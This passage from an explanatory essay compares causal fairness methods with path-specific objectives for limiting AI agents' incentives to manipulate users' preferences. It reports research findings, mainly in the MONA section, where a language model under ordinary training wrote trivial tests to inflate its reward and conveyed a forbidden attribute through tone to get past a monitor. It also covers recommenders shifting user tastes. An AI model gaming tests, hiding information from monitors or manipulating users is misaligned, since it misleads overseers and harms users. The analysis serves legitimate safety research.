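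Race comes before the prediction in this graph, and the model cannot change it. A recommender's action comes before the user's preferences and clicks, and the recommender selects it based on its expected effects. Fairness researchers therefore restrict paths from an attribute to a decision, while an agent's designers restrict paths from a decision to the agent's utility. Everitt and colleagues define one kind of incentive for each direction.

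### Response incentives

A policy responds to a variable X if an intervention on X would change the decision under at least one setting of the noise terms. X has a response incentive if every optimal policy responds to it. In symbols, for every optimal policy there is some value x and some setting of the noise with

- D(x) ≠ D.

The instrumental control incentive from the last section compares U(X(d)) with U, so the hypothetical change starts at the decision, passes through X and ends at the utility. In this section, the change starts at X and ends at the decision.

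To illustrate the grade example with invented numbers, suppose applicants are split equally between two racial groups. A well-funded school takes 80% of the first group and 20% of the second, and its graduates average 70 at university. Everyone else attends a school whose graduates average 60. A model that minimizes squared error predicts 70 or 60 depending on the school. Some applicants would have attended the other school if their race had been different, and their predictions would then have differed by 10 points. Ignoring the school would make the model less accurate, so every optimal policy responds to race even though race is not an input.

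Gender, by contrast, is an input to the model but contains no information about grades, so a policy can ignore it and perform just as well.

The graph test for a response incentive follows the same reasoning. It removes the arrow into the decision from every observation that cannot improve the decision once the other observations are known. A response incentive on X is possible if and only if a directed path from X to the decision remains. In the example, the test removes the arrow from gender but leaves the path from race through high school.

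The same paper proves that all optimal policies are counterfactually unfair with respect to an attribute if and only if the attribute has a response incentive. A policy that may choose at random is counterfactually fair if a different value of the attribute would not change the probability of any decision.

One direction of the theorem is easy to prove. Without a response incentive, some optimal policy never responds to the attribute, so changing the attribute changes nobody's decision and that policy is fair. The converse is harder because a policy can respond to an attribute and still be fair. Suppose a model tosses a coin to choose between two predictions, and the applicant's school determines which prediction heads stands for. Changing an applicant's race could change their school and therefore their prediction, but both predictions would remain equally likely. The theorem implies that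 whenever a fair policy that responds to the attribute is optimal, another optimal policy doesn't respond to it.

Kusner and colleagues, who introduced counterfactual fairness in 2017, had already shown that a decision can be unfair with respect to an attribute only if the attribute is upstream of the decision. Race and gender are both upstream here. The theorem shows that training for accuracy favors unfairness with respect to race but not gender.

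Everitt and colleagues suggest removing the high school from the model's inputs. With the numbers above, the model then predicts 65 for everybody and its mean squared error rises by 25. It is now fair with respect to race, but access to race would now reduce its error. The model would predict 68 for one group and 62 for the other, which would undo 9 points of the 25-point increase. Everitt and colleagues warn that the model can gain this access by accident, when one of the remaining inputs correlates with race.

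This remedy does not work for the recommender. Hiding the user's taste from it leaves the path from the article through the taste to the clicks in place. The agent in the earlier two-equation example observed nothing about the user and still gained 5 clicks by showing the inflammatory article. Hiding the taste would only stop the recommender from catering to it, and the designers want the recommender to do that. Everitt and colleagues similarly note that a response incentive on a shutdown button may be desirable, because the system should shut down when somebody presses it.

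In a diagram with one decision, no variable can have both kinds of incentive, because it would have to come both before and after the decision. But when a recommender chooses an article for a user every day, the user's taste today comes before today's choice and their taste tomorrow comes after it. The designers want the recommender to respond to today's taste without using its choice to shape tomorrow's. The problem of shaping tomorrow's taste has no equivalent in fairness research as long as the attribute is fixed.

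### Effects in labels and in predictions

A response incentive counts every path from the attribute to the decision, so someone who considers the high school a legitimate basis for predicting grades will find the theorem too strict. Carey and colleagues illustrate this problem with a model that predicts car accidents from a driver's address and marital status. In their example, race affects where people live, and the address affects how many accidents get recorded but not how many happen. They note that some people might accept the address as a reasonable input. They leave a path-specific version of the response incentive to future work, and the 2021 paper postpones it again.

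Everitt, Ortega and colleagues had already proposed a test, in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019), that doesn't require labeling paths as fair or unfair. The test is whether the model would predict better if it also had the attribute as an input. If it would not, they argue, the model has no incentive to infer the attribute. Carey and colleagues suggest combining this test with the response-incentive test and counting unfairness as incentivized only when both are positive.

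The accident model passes, because race adds nothing once the address is known. The grade model passes too, even though all its optimal policies are counterfactually unfair. A model passes the combined test whenever it already observes everything through which race could help it predict. When an insurer sets prices by neighborhood, people disagree about whether such a model is fair, so the test doesn't remove the need to judge the paths.

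Ashurst, Carey and colleagues (2022), in *Why Fair Labels Can Yield Unfair Predictions*, took a different approach. The team included Chiappa from the fairness literature and Carey and Everitt from the work on agents. They compare a path's effect on the model's predictions with its effect on the labels, the recorded outcomes that the model learns to predict. The path-specific introduced effect is

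- |path-specific effect on the prediction| − |path-specific effect on the label|.

In their example, human reviewers score résumés and a model learns to imitate the scores. Degrees in mathematics and statistics are equally valuable, and reviewers give both 5 points. They then unfairly add a point for men and subtract one for women. Men make up 80% of the mathematicians and women 80% of the statisticians. The model sees only the degree, so it predicts the average score for each degree, 5.6 for mathematics and 4.4 for statistics.

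With equal numbers of men and women, the path through the degree now lowers the average woman's prediction by 0.72 relative to the average man's. The reviewers value the degrees equally, so the same path has no effect on their scores, and the introduced effect is 0.72. An auditor who regards degrees as a fair criterion and looks only at the model could easily approve this path. The overall gap falls from 2 points in the labels to 0.72 in the predictions, so an auditor who looks only at that gap would see an improvement.

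The same thing happens in the job-applicant model from the first section. When the company refits its model without sex as an input, the effect through the test rises from 8 to 9.5, so the introduced effect is 1.5. Ashurst and colleagues warn that a method that only suppresses the unfair paths may cause this kind of shift onto an allowed path.

Adding gender as an input to the résumé model would remove gender's effect on the prediction through the degree. The model would learn to predict 6 for men and 4 for women whatever their degree, but the full 2-point direct effect would return. Ashurst and colleagues prove that, under squared error and similar losses, a model given the attribute as an input has no incentive to make the overall gap larger than it is in the labels. That result helps when the labels are fair, but here they aren't, so the developers would have to remove the direct effect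 separately, leaving a prediction of 5 for everybody.

Their graph test is close to the missing path-specific response incentive. An incentive for a positive introduced effect is possible if and only if at least one of the chosen paths reaches the prediction through an input that can improve it. But the measure is a difference between averages, so it can miss individual effects that cancel out.

The test also doesn't show how common the problem is. Ashurst and colleagues measured how often the overall gap between groups grew in 1,000 random models whose graphs allowed an incentive to widen it. With a loss that rewards only exactly correct predictions, the gap grew by more than 0.01 in 20% of the models. In a second set of 1,000, with losses such as squared error, it did so in 16%.

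An agent has no equivalent of the predictor's label. The reviewers' scores exist whether or not anyone trains a model on them, so they provide an independent measure of how much the degree matters. A recommender's data contains no such measure of how strongly an article should act through the user's taste, so the designers have to supply the comparison themselves by choosing a default action.

### Choosing the default action

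The data determine which values of a sensitive attribute to compare. Applicants in the running example are men or women, so the analyst compares those two groups. The choice of reference group can still affect the result. In the version of the model with the extra S × M term, the direct effect is 3 when averaged over women's scores and 5 when averaged over men's, but the analyst can report both figures. Counterfactual fairness needs no reference group, because it requires the same decision for every pair of attribute values.

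An agent may have thousands of possible actions, with no natural baseline among them. Suppose a recommender can show a news article, which keeps the user calm, or an outrage article, which agitates them. Clicks depend on both the article and the user's mood.

| Article | Calm user | Agitated user |
|---|---|---|
| News | 5 clicks | 2 clicks |
| Outrage | 3 clicks | 9 clicks |

Showing news leaves the user calm and earns 5 clicks, while showing outrage leaves the user agitated and earns 9, so an ordinary agent shows outrage. A path-specific objective instead scores both actions as if the user had the mood that the default action would have produced. If the default is news, the user is treated as calm, and news earns 5 clicks and outrage 3, so the agent shows news. If the default is outrage, the user is treated as agitated, and news earns 2 and outrage 9, so the agent shows outrage, as it would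 without the safeguard.

The proof by Farquhar and colleagues covers both defaults. The agent can't raise its score by changing the user's mood in either case, so it has no control incentive. But each default makes itself true. An agent that assumes a calm user shows news, which keeps the user calm, while an agent that assumes an agitated user shows outrage, which makes the user agitated. The designers therefore wouldn't notice a mistaken forecast.

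The default made no difference in the earlier recommender example, where the inflammatory article lost 3 clicks at every level of taste. It matters here because the user's mood changes which article does better. Outrage loses 2 clicks with a calm user and gains 7 with an agitated one. If the user would be agitated with probability p under the default, the agent shows outrage when

- 7p > 2(1 − p), which means p > 2/9, or about 22%.

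If the default picks between the two articles at random, p is one half. Outrage then earns 6 clicks on average and news earns 3.5, so this default leads to outrage, even though random choice may sound neutral. Farquhar and colleagues use a uniformly random policy as a baseline in one of their experiments.

Farquhar and colleagues say that some defaults give more useful comparisons than others, and they leave the choice to the designer. News and outrage both meet their conditions for a default, since neither depends on the action being evaluated or the policy being trained.

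A designer who picks news because calm users are better off has ranked the user's possible moods. But one reason for calling a state delicate was that people may be unable to rank its values, or may have no right to. The designer could avoid ranking moods directly by using as a standard what the user would have read on a service that lists articles by date. This standard is reasonable, but it needs justification. If the designer instead used what the user would otherwise have read, and every competing service showed outrage, the standard would be a feed full of outrage.

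A more cautious designer could try several defaults and accept only an action that is best under all of them. This resembles counterfactual fairness, which requires a decision to hold for every pair of attribute values. In the example above, no action is best under every default.

Choosing a reference value also has different consequences in the two fields. An analyst who uses women as the reference group does not change any applicant's sex, but a designer who uses outrage as the default gets an agent that shows outrage to its users, who become agitated.

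### Intervening on sex and on preferences

Some critics doubt that sex or race can have causal effects. The statisticians Donald Rubin and Paul Holland coined the slogan "no causation without manipulation", which limits causal claims to things an experimenter could change. Pearl and the philosopher Clark Glymour reject this limit, arguing that something can be a cause even if nobody can manipulate it.

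In *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) make a different objection, which better technology for intervening would not answer. They challenge modularity, the assumption that each mechanism in a causal graph can change while the others stay the same. Path-specific effects depend on this assumption. For example, to separate the two routes from sex to admission at Berkeley, an analyst changes sex along the direct arrow and leaves the choice of department as it was.

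Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that this treats sex as a bodily trait that exists apart from its social consequences and causes them. In their view, many of these supposed effects are part of what it means to be a woman or a man in a particular society. If applying to certain departments is part of what sex is, the analyst cannot change sex while holding the choice of department fixed. They add that the social meaning of sex is what makes sex discrimination a distinctive wrong, so a graph that leaves out that meaning no longer captures the discrimination it was supposed to measure. They propose diagramming what makes up a social category instead of what it causes.

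*The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) describes a related requirement that anyone imagining a person with a different social category must first say what the category is and what changing it would mean. There is no agreement on how to define these categories. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (Kasirzadeh and Smart, 2021) offers principles for spelling out the assumptions behind such counterfactuals, but does not ask researchers to give them up.

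Experiments with identical résumés under different names justify part of the causal model, because an experimenter can change the name. But the name has no effect on the applicant's test score, so the experiments justify only the direct path. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think that most interpretations of even these experiments repeat the mistake about what sex is.

This objection does not apply to the source variable when that variable is an agent's action. Engineers can show news to one randomly chosen group of users and outrage-provoking content to another, and they can say what they changed without a theory of social categories.

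The difficulty can return for the mediator, which here is the user's mood or taste. To score an article that provokes outrage, a path-specific objective combines that article with the mood or taste the user would have had after reading something else. This is easy in the recommender simulation by Farquhar and colleagues, where each of ten types of user has some probability of clicking on each of ten types of article. These probabilities are the user's preferences, and they change during the simulation because users become more interested in whatever the system shows them. The preferences are a table of numbers, so holding them fixed means calculating the score with the initial table.

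Real people have no such table, and it is less clear what holding their preferences fixed would mean. The simulation also gives each type of user a loyalty value, which determines how often they come back. The designers treat preferences as delicate but allow the agent to build loyalty by providing a good service. The simulation stores preferences and loyalty as separate variables, but a person may keep returning to a service because they have come to like what it shows. That liking is part of both their loyalty and their taste, so a designer cannot hold one fixed and let the other change, and the modularity problem recurs in the middle of the path.

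The problem is less damaging here than in fairness, because the objective can work even with an inaccurate value. Any value that doesn't depend on the action removes the control incentive on the variable the designers have labeled as preferences, even if no real user could have those preferences. An inaccurate value may lead the agent to choose poor articles, but the agent gains nothing by changing that variable.

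The greater danger is that the label leaves out part of the user's taste. If that part is recorded as loyalty, the agent still has an incentive to influence it. Carey and colleagues warn more generally that the absence of an incentive on one variable means little in practice if another variable acts as its proxy. An agent that tries to build loyalty may choose the same articles as one that tries to change tastes.

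How serious this is depends on the mediator. If the delicate state is a reward function stored in a file, engineers can copy and restore the file, so the value it would have had is well defined. In the barging example, the person's position on the path is nearly as clear. Political opinions are closer to the case of sex, because holding an opinion consists partly of reading, clicking and arguing in ways that are drawn in the graph as its effects. To hold an opinion fixed, designers would first have to decide which of these habits are part of the opinion and which are effects of it.

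## Removing an effect and removing the incentive to use it

A path-specific objective for a recommender ignores whatever an action achieves by changing a user's taste. Even if the designers have agreed on what counts as taste and have chosen a sensible default action, this objective guarantees less than a fairness constraint does.

Nabi and Shpitser's constraint limits an effect. In their COMPAS test, it allowed race almost no average effect on the prediction along the direct path, at least in the distribution where they imposed it. A path-specific objective limits only what the agent gains from an effect.

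In the earlier example, the inflammatory article lost 3 clicks directly and gained 8 by shifting the user's taste by 2 units. Suppose instead that the user enjoys the article, so it gains 1 click directly. The path-specific agent scores it at 1 and the ordinary article at 0, so it shows the inflammatory one. The user's taste still shifts by 2 units, as it would with an agent that maximizes clicks.

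The objective can even make the effect larger, because it removes the agent's incentive to protect the user's interest as well as its incentive to exploit it. For example, an article might gain 1 click today but put the user off the whole subject, which loses 8 clicks later. An agent that maximizes total clicks avoids this article because showing it loses 7 clicks overall. The path-specific agent doesn't count the 8 lost clicks, so it shows the article.

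An analyst can rewrite the formula that turns an applicant's sex into a rating, but a recommender's designers have no such control over how articles change people. To impose a limit like the one used in path-specific fairness, they have to restrict the agent's actions. For example, to keep the average shift in taste to 0.5 units, they could have the recommender show the inflammatory article to at most one user in four.

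### The stability premise

Farquhar and colleagues argue that an agent is unlikely to harm the delicate state if two premises hold. The first is that the agent has no incentive to control the state. The second is that the state is stable, which means that behaviour aimed at something else is unlikely to harm it. Their proof supports only the first premise.

"Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives" compares a stable but manipulable state to a puzzle box, which opens easily if someone presses the right spots but stays shut if they fumble with it or use it as a mallet. Another example is a website that makes users type a command before it deletes their files, which prevents accidents but doesn't stop an attacker. Path-specific objectives suit systems like these, where accidents are unlikely to do harm but deliberate interference easily can.

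An agent that optimizes a path-specific objective searches for the action that scores best along the allowed paths, and that action may happen to cause the effect that the agent has no incentive to use. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a user for whom the most interesting content would also be radicalizing. An agent that only looks for interesting content will radicalize this user as reliably as an agent that intends to.

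Proving that a state is stable is much harder than proving that it is unstable, which takes only one example. By definition, some behaviour can easily harm a manipulable state, so nobody can show that it is safe under all behaviour, only under the behaviour a particular agent is likely to engage in. Farquhar and colleagues accept that stability is therefore an empirical matter and a question of degree.

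They think the assumption may be reasonable for systems that engineers can isolate, such as the implementation of a reward function, and for systems that already withstand competing pressures, such as political preferences. The assumption seems weaker for political preferences. People may hold steady views when many sources influence them in different directions, but a recommender that picks most of what someone reads can replace many of those sources.

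Stability is also hardest to test where designers most need it. One reason to call a state delicate is that people may be unable to say which of its values are harmful, and without knowing that, an experimenter can't tell whether a side effect did harm. The experimenter can measure how far users' preferences moved, but judging whether the movement was bad is much harder.

### The content recommendation experiment

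Farquhar and colleagues tested their method on a simulation from *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020). Auto-induced distributional shift occurs when an algorithm's behaviour changes its own input data. This can be useful, as when a collision alarm makes drivers brake and prevents the crashes it predicts. It is a problem when a recommender becomes more accurate by making its users more predictable.

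Krueger and colleagues distinguish an incentive that is present from one that is revealed. An incentive for a behaviour is present if the behaviour would improve performance, and revealed if the training method would lead a learner to adopt it. A recommender that learns only from the next click may never learn to change its users, even though doing so could improve its performance, so the incentive is present but hidden.

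A small change in training can reveal the incentive. Krueger and colleagues used population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Each learner is still trained only on the current step, but selection is based on results after several steps, so it favours learners that happened to make their environment easier.

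One experiment tested this with a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays each round against its own previous move. An agent that defects gains half a point now but loses a full point in the next round, so an agent trained only for the current reward should defect. Ordinary training produced such agents, but population-based training with large populations often produced agents that cooperated with their future selves.

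Even without a population, the standard Q-learning algorithm, set to ignore all future reward, kept cooperating 80–90% of the time in three of five runs. The learner usually repeated its last move, so cooperation usually followed cooperation, which made it look more rewarding than it was. This also matters for the first premise of the safety argument, because removing future reward from the objective did not reliably produce an agent that behaved as if future reward didn't matter.

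As in the last section's simulation, users in the recommendation simulation become more interested in whatever the system shows them. Krueger and colleagues found that population-based training made the recommender more accurate but also shifted users' interests faster and further. The extra shift appeared only in recommenders that were more than 60% accurate.

Farquhar and colleagues ran the simulation for 2,000 steps with each of 100 random seeds. They changed the score that decides which recommenders to copy, so that it used preferences supplied by a baseline instead of counting clicks from users as they had become. They tried all three kinds of baseline: the users' initial preferences as a fixed state, a recommender that picks articles at random, and the rule that favourite topics grow slightly at every step.

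All three reduced the drift in preferences by similar amounts, though the random recommender reduced it slightly more, and none meaningfully reduced accuracy. Loyalty changed as much as before, as intended. The extra calculations added less than 15% to the training time.

However, preferences still drifted. Even random recommendations caused some drift, because simulated users come to like whatever they see. An accurate recommender causes more, because it keeps showing people the same topics. In this environment, a recommender cannot serve users well without also changing their preferences, whatever its incentives. Farquhar and colleagues take this result to show that removing the incentive does not make an agent safe when the delicate state is unstable.

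Their comparison with context swapping, an older method from Krueger and colleagues, shows this more clearly. Context swapping moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so a learner that works to make its users predictable leaves the benefit to the next learner. The method worked well in the prisoner's dilemma but not in the recommendation simulation.

Farquhar and colleagues found that swapping slowed the drift at first but increased it later. The recommenders learned more slowly when their users kept changing, so their early recommendations were less accurate and less repetitive. But the variety also regularized the recommenders by keeping them from fitting the quirks of one group of users. The recommenders ended up more accurate, showed people their favourite topics more often and shifted preferences further. Swapping also weakens the incentive without removing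 it, because the learners eventually return to the same copies.

The simulation's users drift by construction, so these results provide little evidence about whether real preferences are stable. They show that the size of the drift depends on the recommender's accuracy as well as on what it gains from the drift. In their later post on incentives, Ward and colleagues still listed as further work a test of how much path-specific objectives reduce manipulation in practice. They added that researchers may first need to understand human agency better to measure any improvement.

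### Influence through a correlated variable

Everything the system shows in the simulation changes the user, so drift is hard to avoid. *Counterfactual Control Incentives* (Armstrong and Gorman, 2021) describes a different problem, in which an agent keeps choosing the manipulative action even though its objective gives no credit for the manipulation.

Their example is a mobile game that matches new players with opponents and earns money when players buy weapons. A longsword and a flashy, more expensive mace are equally good. If a new player loses to an expert with the mace, the player concludes that the mace is better and buys it. The designers want to stop the system from exploiting this, so they have it predict what the player would buy if the player's ranking of the weapons had stayed the same.

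Watching an expert also teaches the player how to use the expert's weapon, so the choice of opponent changes both the player's skills and their ranking.

| Opponent's weapon | Player learns to use | Player's ranking | Purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longsword | Longsword | Weapons equal | Longsword |
| Mace | Mace | Mace better | Mace |
| Mace, with the original ranking restored | Mace | Weapons equal | Unknown |

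The system needs the last row to calculate its score, but that combination doesn't occur in its data. In one possible model, the ranking causes the purchase, so the missing entry is "longsword", which removes the manipulation. In another, the player's skill causes the purchase and the entry is "mace". Both models fit every match in the data. With the second, the system keeps sending out opponents with maces, as it would have without the designers' change.

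When the designers remove a variable, a correlated one partly replaces it, as the test score did when the company dropped sex from its rating model.

More data may not solve the problem. Armstrong and Gorman imagine that the only players who learn to use the mace without changing their ranking are artists who buy it for its looks and barely notice how powerful the weapons are. The system would then choose opponents for everyone based on how these artists behave.

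The ranking can change even when the model is correct. Suppose players buy the mace because they have learned to use it. The agent then has a legitimate reason, by its designers' standards, to choose opponents with maces, and every such match also raises the player's opinion of the mace. The agent systematically changes the ranking even though it has no incentive to do so. Armstrong and Gorman connect this to mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one variable tells you about another. When a delicate state shares information with something the agent is rewarded for pursuing, pursuing it tends to change the state as well.

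The researchers who had defined control incentives agreed that the absence of an incentive doesn't protect a variable from side effects, and they renamed the concept "instrumental control incentive" to make the distinction clearer. The reply was that "side effect" understates the danger, because the agent can learn to behave as if it were specifically manipulating the variable.

A commenter on the post defended the construction with a case where it helps. A site shows five links in sequence, and the user leaves at the first one they don't click. They click a cat post with probability 50% and a panda post with probability 40%, but after clicking one panda post they love pandas and click every later one. Showing five panda posts earns 2 clicks on average, and showing five cat posts earns 0.97. An agent that ignores the change of opinion values the panda series at 0.66 clicks, so it shows cats.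 The safeguard works here because the manipulative option is worth less than the alternative once the change of opinion is left out.

In the weapons game, the same commenter suggested protecting the player's skills in the same way as the ranking. The designers could also protect every other variable that carries influence, but each added protection would leave the agent less able to earn money. The commenter observed that if they protected them all, it would be simpler to choose opponents at random.

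### Penalizing the effect itself

Designers who do not want to rely on stability can penalize the influence directly. An impact penalty is based on the difference between the state after the agent's action and the state under some baseline. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues developed this idea for preferences in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022). They argue that keeping a recommender from reasoning about manipulation isn't enough, because systems without such reasoning can also influence users in systematically undesirable ways.

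Their method first predicts how a new recommender would change users' preferences before anyone deploys it. A neural network learns from past interactions to estimate a user's preferences at each step, using an assumed rule for how people choose among items. The designers then simulate the same users with the new recommender and track how the estimated preferences change. In simulated tests, these forecasts were almost as good as those that used the true rules of preference change.

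The designers also need to decide which changes to allow. Carroll and colleagues define "safe shifts", a set of changes that people trust not to be especially harmful, and measure how far a recommender departs from them:

- distance = the sum over time of E[value of the chosen item under actual preferences − value of the same item under safe preferences].

For example, if an article is worth 9 to the user under their changed preferences and 5 under the safe preferences, it adds 4 to the distance. If the designer subtracts this distance from engagement, the article scores 9 − 4 = 5, its value under the safe preferences. This is close to a path-specific score, except that the user still chooses the article with their changed preferences, so a path from the recommendation through the preferences to the score remains. If the designer gives the penalty a weight of 2, the article scores 9 − 8 =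 1, and a recommender does better with an article worth 5 under both sets of preferences.

Carroll and colleagues simulated users whose preferences respond to what they see. A recommender trained with reinforcement learning pushed these preferences toward a single point, and a myopic recommender, which considered only current preferences, did the same to a lesser degree. On their measure, the reinforcement learner was 35% worse than the myopic recommender, which was 40% worse than a recommender trained with their penalty.

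These figures depend on the definition of a safe shift. One option is to allow no change from the user's initial preferences, which Carroll and colleagues consider very crude because people change their minds all the time. Another is to allow "natural" shifts, which they approximate as the changes that random recommendations would cause. Farquhar and colleagues treated drift under random recommendations as a sign that their environment was unstable, whereas this definition counts such drift as safe. Neither approach establishes whether the random recommender's effect on people is good.

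No list of safe shifts will be complete, so the method also penalizes harmless changes, as Carroll and colleagues acknowledge. It can even penalize good ones, such as a lasting interest in biology that someone gains from a documentary but would not have gained from random recommendations. Krueger and colleagues want to allow changes that come from good arguments or evidence.

Ward and colleagues say that an agent with an impact measure tries to avoid influencing the user's preferences, while an agent with a path-specific objective doesn't try to influence them. The penalized agent may therefore have a reason to discourage new interests. The path-specific agent has no such reason, but it also has no reason to avoid a large side effect. Combining the methods would limit the side effect but bring back part of the incentive to discourage new interests.

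### Intention and side effects

Philosophers and lawyers have long distinguished what someone intends from what they merely foresee. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) formalizes this distinction by defining intention in causal influence diagrams. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome of its action if another action would have been just as good for the agent, had it been guaranteed to produce the same outcome.

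In one example, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance and destroys Alice's car in the process. If he were guaranteed the insurance money anyway, he would no longer want to start the fire, so he intends to get the money. If the car's destruction were guaranteed, he would still start the fire, so he does not intend to destroy the car, even though he knows he will.

The original recommender example fits the definition. The agent that maximizes clicks shows the inflammatory article and earns 5, but if the shift in taste were guaranteed, it would earn 8 by showing the ordinary article. The agent therefore shows the inflammatory article in order to shift the user's taste. When the article also gains a click directly, a path-specific agent shows it for that click alone and is in Bob's position with respect to the car.

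Ward and colleagues prove that the graph test for intention is the same as the test for an instrumental control incentive. This supports Farquhar and colleagues' claim that their method creates an agent that does not intend to influence the delicate state, as long as the agent has really adopted the modified objective.

The agent may still be to blame. The formal definition covers direct intent, where the agent wants the outcome. Lawyers also recognize indirect intent, which includes the almost certain side effects of what somebody directly intends. A path-specific agent that can predict it will radicalize a user, but shows the content anyway because it is interesting, lacks direct intent but could easily meet the standard for indirect intent.

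Ward and colleagues also propose a behavioural test, in which an observer guarantees the outcome and checks whether the agent changes its behaviour. They apply it to an agent trained on CoinRun, a video game in which the coin is normally at the right-hand end of each level. When researchers put the coin in front of the agent, it still ran to the end, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for its behaviour. An agent trained with coins in many places did change course.

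The test is harder to apply to language models. GPT-4 gave an English translation of French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Applied naively, the test implies that GPT-4 had translated the text in order to teach the user to make explosives. More likely, the added sentence made the request look suspicious. To apply the test properly, an observer must guarantee the outcome without changing anything else the model responds to.

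For a recommender, this kind of test can distinguish systems that a measurement of drift cannot. Two systems can show the same articles and change users by the same amount, even though one chooses the articles to cause that change and the other chooses them to get immediate clicks. They differ only in what they would do if the change were guaranteed. By contrast, a fairness auditor who wants to limit the effect of sex on a rating doesn't need to know why the model has that effect.

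### Evidence from language models

*MONA* applies the same idea to later steps of a task, instead of a named delicate state, by training an agent on its immediate reward and an overseer's approval. The paper states that this method removes only the incentive that training creates and does not guarantee that the agent will avoid multi-step reward hacking.

Researchers tested MONA in 2025 on two tasks for Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, and on a simple grid game. In the first task, the model writes tests for a program and then writes the program. The reward for the tests depends on whether they are correct, but not on whether they cover the whole problem. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests and then code that passed them. It earned a high reward but did badly on better tests it had not seen. With MONA, it earned less reward but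 wrote better programs.

The second task is close to a fairness experiment. The model summarizes a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decides on the loan from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicts the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicts it only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model conveyed the applicant's nationality through the tone of its summaries, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When the researchers switched the nationalities, its performance fell sharply, while the MONA model's barely changed. The MONA model scored about as well as is possible without using nationality.

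Here, removing the incentive also removed the effect. The agent had little reason to encode nationality in the summary if it gained nothing from the later decision. In the recommendation simulation, by contrast, accurate recommendations change preferences whether or not the agent gains from the change.

The result also depended on where the approval came from. In one variant, the researchers had a frozen copy of the model make the loan decision and scored the summary by the outcome. The dependence on nationality came back because the agent learned to write summaries whose tone influenced the frozen copy. The approval therefore has to come from an overseer's judgement of the plan, not from what happens afterwards. This limits the agent to strategies whose value the overseer can foresee. The researchers do not recommend the method for current systems, which they think people can still monitor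 in other ways.

The loan experiment showed that incentives are not the only source of behaviour. The researchers reversed the sign of the monitor's penalty by mistake, so ordinary training rewarded the model for mentioning nationality. The model still didn't mention it and continued to convey nationality through tone. They think this was because the model tended to avoid the subject before training.

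## Identifying path-specific effects across several decisions

To train a recommender on a path-specific objective, its designers need to know how many clicks an article would get if the user's taste had developed as it would have after the default article. Nobody can observe this, so the designers have to calculate it from data or experiments. This is often possible for a single decision, but when an agent makes several decisions in a row, even the results of every possible experiment are generally not enough.

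### The recanting witness

Calculating a path-specific effect from data takes two steps. The first is to work out the results of experiments that set variables by hand, which hidden common causes can make impossible. The second is to work out the path-specific effect from those results. Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005) studied the second step in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*. They assumed that the result of every experiment on the variables in the graph is known, and asked which path-specific effects those results determine.

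In their example, the AIDS drug AZT can cause pneumonia and severe headaches. Patients take antibiotics for the pneumonia and painkillers for the headaches. Everything except the headaches affects survival directly. Suppose a researcher wants to know how AZT affects survival when antibiotic use stays as it would have been without the drug. Pneumonia must then take two values at once: its value with AZT for its direct effect on survival, and its value without AZT for its effect on antibiotic use. No set of experiments can determine the answer. Experiments can determine the answer to the same question about painkillers, because headaches affect survival only through painkillers and the researcher can cut the arrow from AZT to headaches instead.

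Avin and colleagues call a variable like pneumonia a recanting witness, because its story changes from one path to another. A variable W, other than the source, is a recanting witness if

- a path of counted arrows leads from the source to W,
- a path of counted arrows leads from W to the outcome, and
- another path from W to the outcome contains an excluded arrow.

Experiments cannot identify the effect if the graph has a witness, but they can if it has none and the noise terms are independent. Without a witness, the researcher can move every cut upstream until all the cut arrows start at the source. Each variable then needs only one value, which an ordinary experiment can supply.

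Farquhar and colleagues restate this criterion with what looks like a stray "no", which would make an effect unidentifiable when there is no witness. Their example shows they mean the opposite. Their version is also too broad, because it lets the path from the source to W contain excluded arrows. A variable that the source reaches only through excluded arrows keeps its default value everywhere, so it causes no conflict.

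Witnesses can also occur in fairness problems. Suppose the company in the job-applicant example uses the test score both to rate applicants and to decide who gets coaching, which raises the rating further. If the company considers the score's direct effect on the rating fair but its effect through coaching unfair, the score is a witness. To measure the fair part of the effect, an analyst needs to use a man's actual score in the rating and the score he would have had as a woman in the coaching decision.

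The linear model still gives an answer, because it makes every man's score exactly 2 points higher than it would be if he were a woman. The effect along the allowed path is 2 × 4 = 8, as before. Avin and colleagues note that linear models in general don't face this obstacle. An analyst who doesn't trust the linear model can avoid the witness by treating everything that passes through the test as fair, or everything as unfair. This judgement is cruder, but the analyst can calculate its consequences.

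### Why several decisions create a witness

In the general decision process of Farquhar and colleagues, an agent's first action affects the next ordinary state, S₁. For the recommender, S₁ might be how loyal the user is after reading the first article. A loyal user visits more often and clicks more, which the objective counts. The extra visits also change the user's tastes, which the objective excludes. Loyalty is therefore a recanting witness, so to score the article, the designers need to know how loyal the same user would be after reading it and after reading the default article instead.

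This happens whenever the general process lasts more than one step. With a single step, S₁ has no later delicate state to affect. The designers cut only the arrow from the action to the delicate state, and that arrow starts at the source, so there is no witness.

Suppose the user's loyalty had no direct effect on later tastes. S₁ would still be a witness if the agent took it into account, because the agent would choose its next article partly based on loyalty, and that article could change the user's tastes. The problem disappears only in special cases, such as when the agent follows a fixed sequence of actions whatever happens.

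A fairness analyst can sometimes avoid a recanting witness by changing which paths count as unfair. In a process with several decisions, the witness arises because the agent may influence the ordinary state but gets no credit for that state's effect on the delicate state, and this same feature makes the objective useful.

### Two models that no experiment can tell apart

Suppose a website chooses between an old layout (A = 0) and a new one (A = 1). W is the topic a user reads about, either sport or politics. Users develop a taste for whatever they read about, so their taste, the delicate state Z, takes the value of W. A user clicks (U = 1) when the topic matches their taste and doesn't (U = 0) otherwise. The designers exclude the arrow from W to Z and make the old layout the default.

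A fair coin stands for everything about a user that determines their topic. In model 1, the layout does not affect the topic. In model 2, the new layout switches every user to the other topic.

| Coin | Topic under old layout | Topic under new layout, model 1 | Topic under new layout, model 2 |
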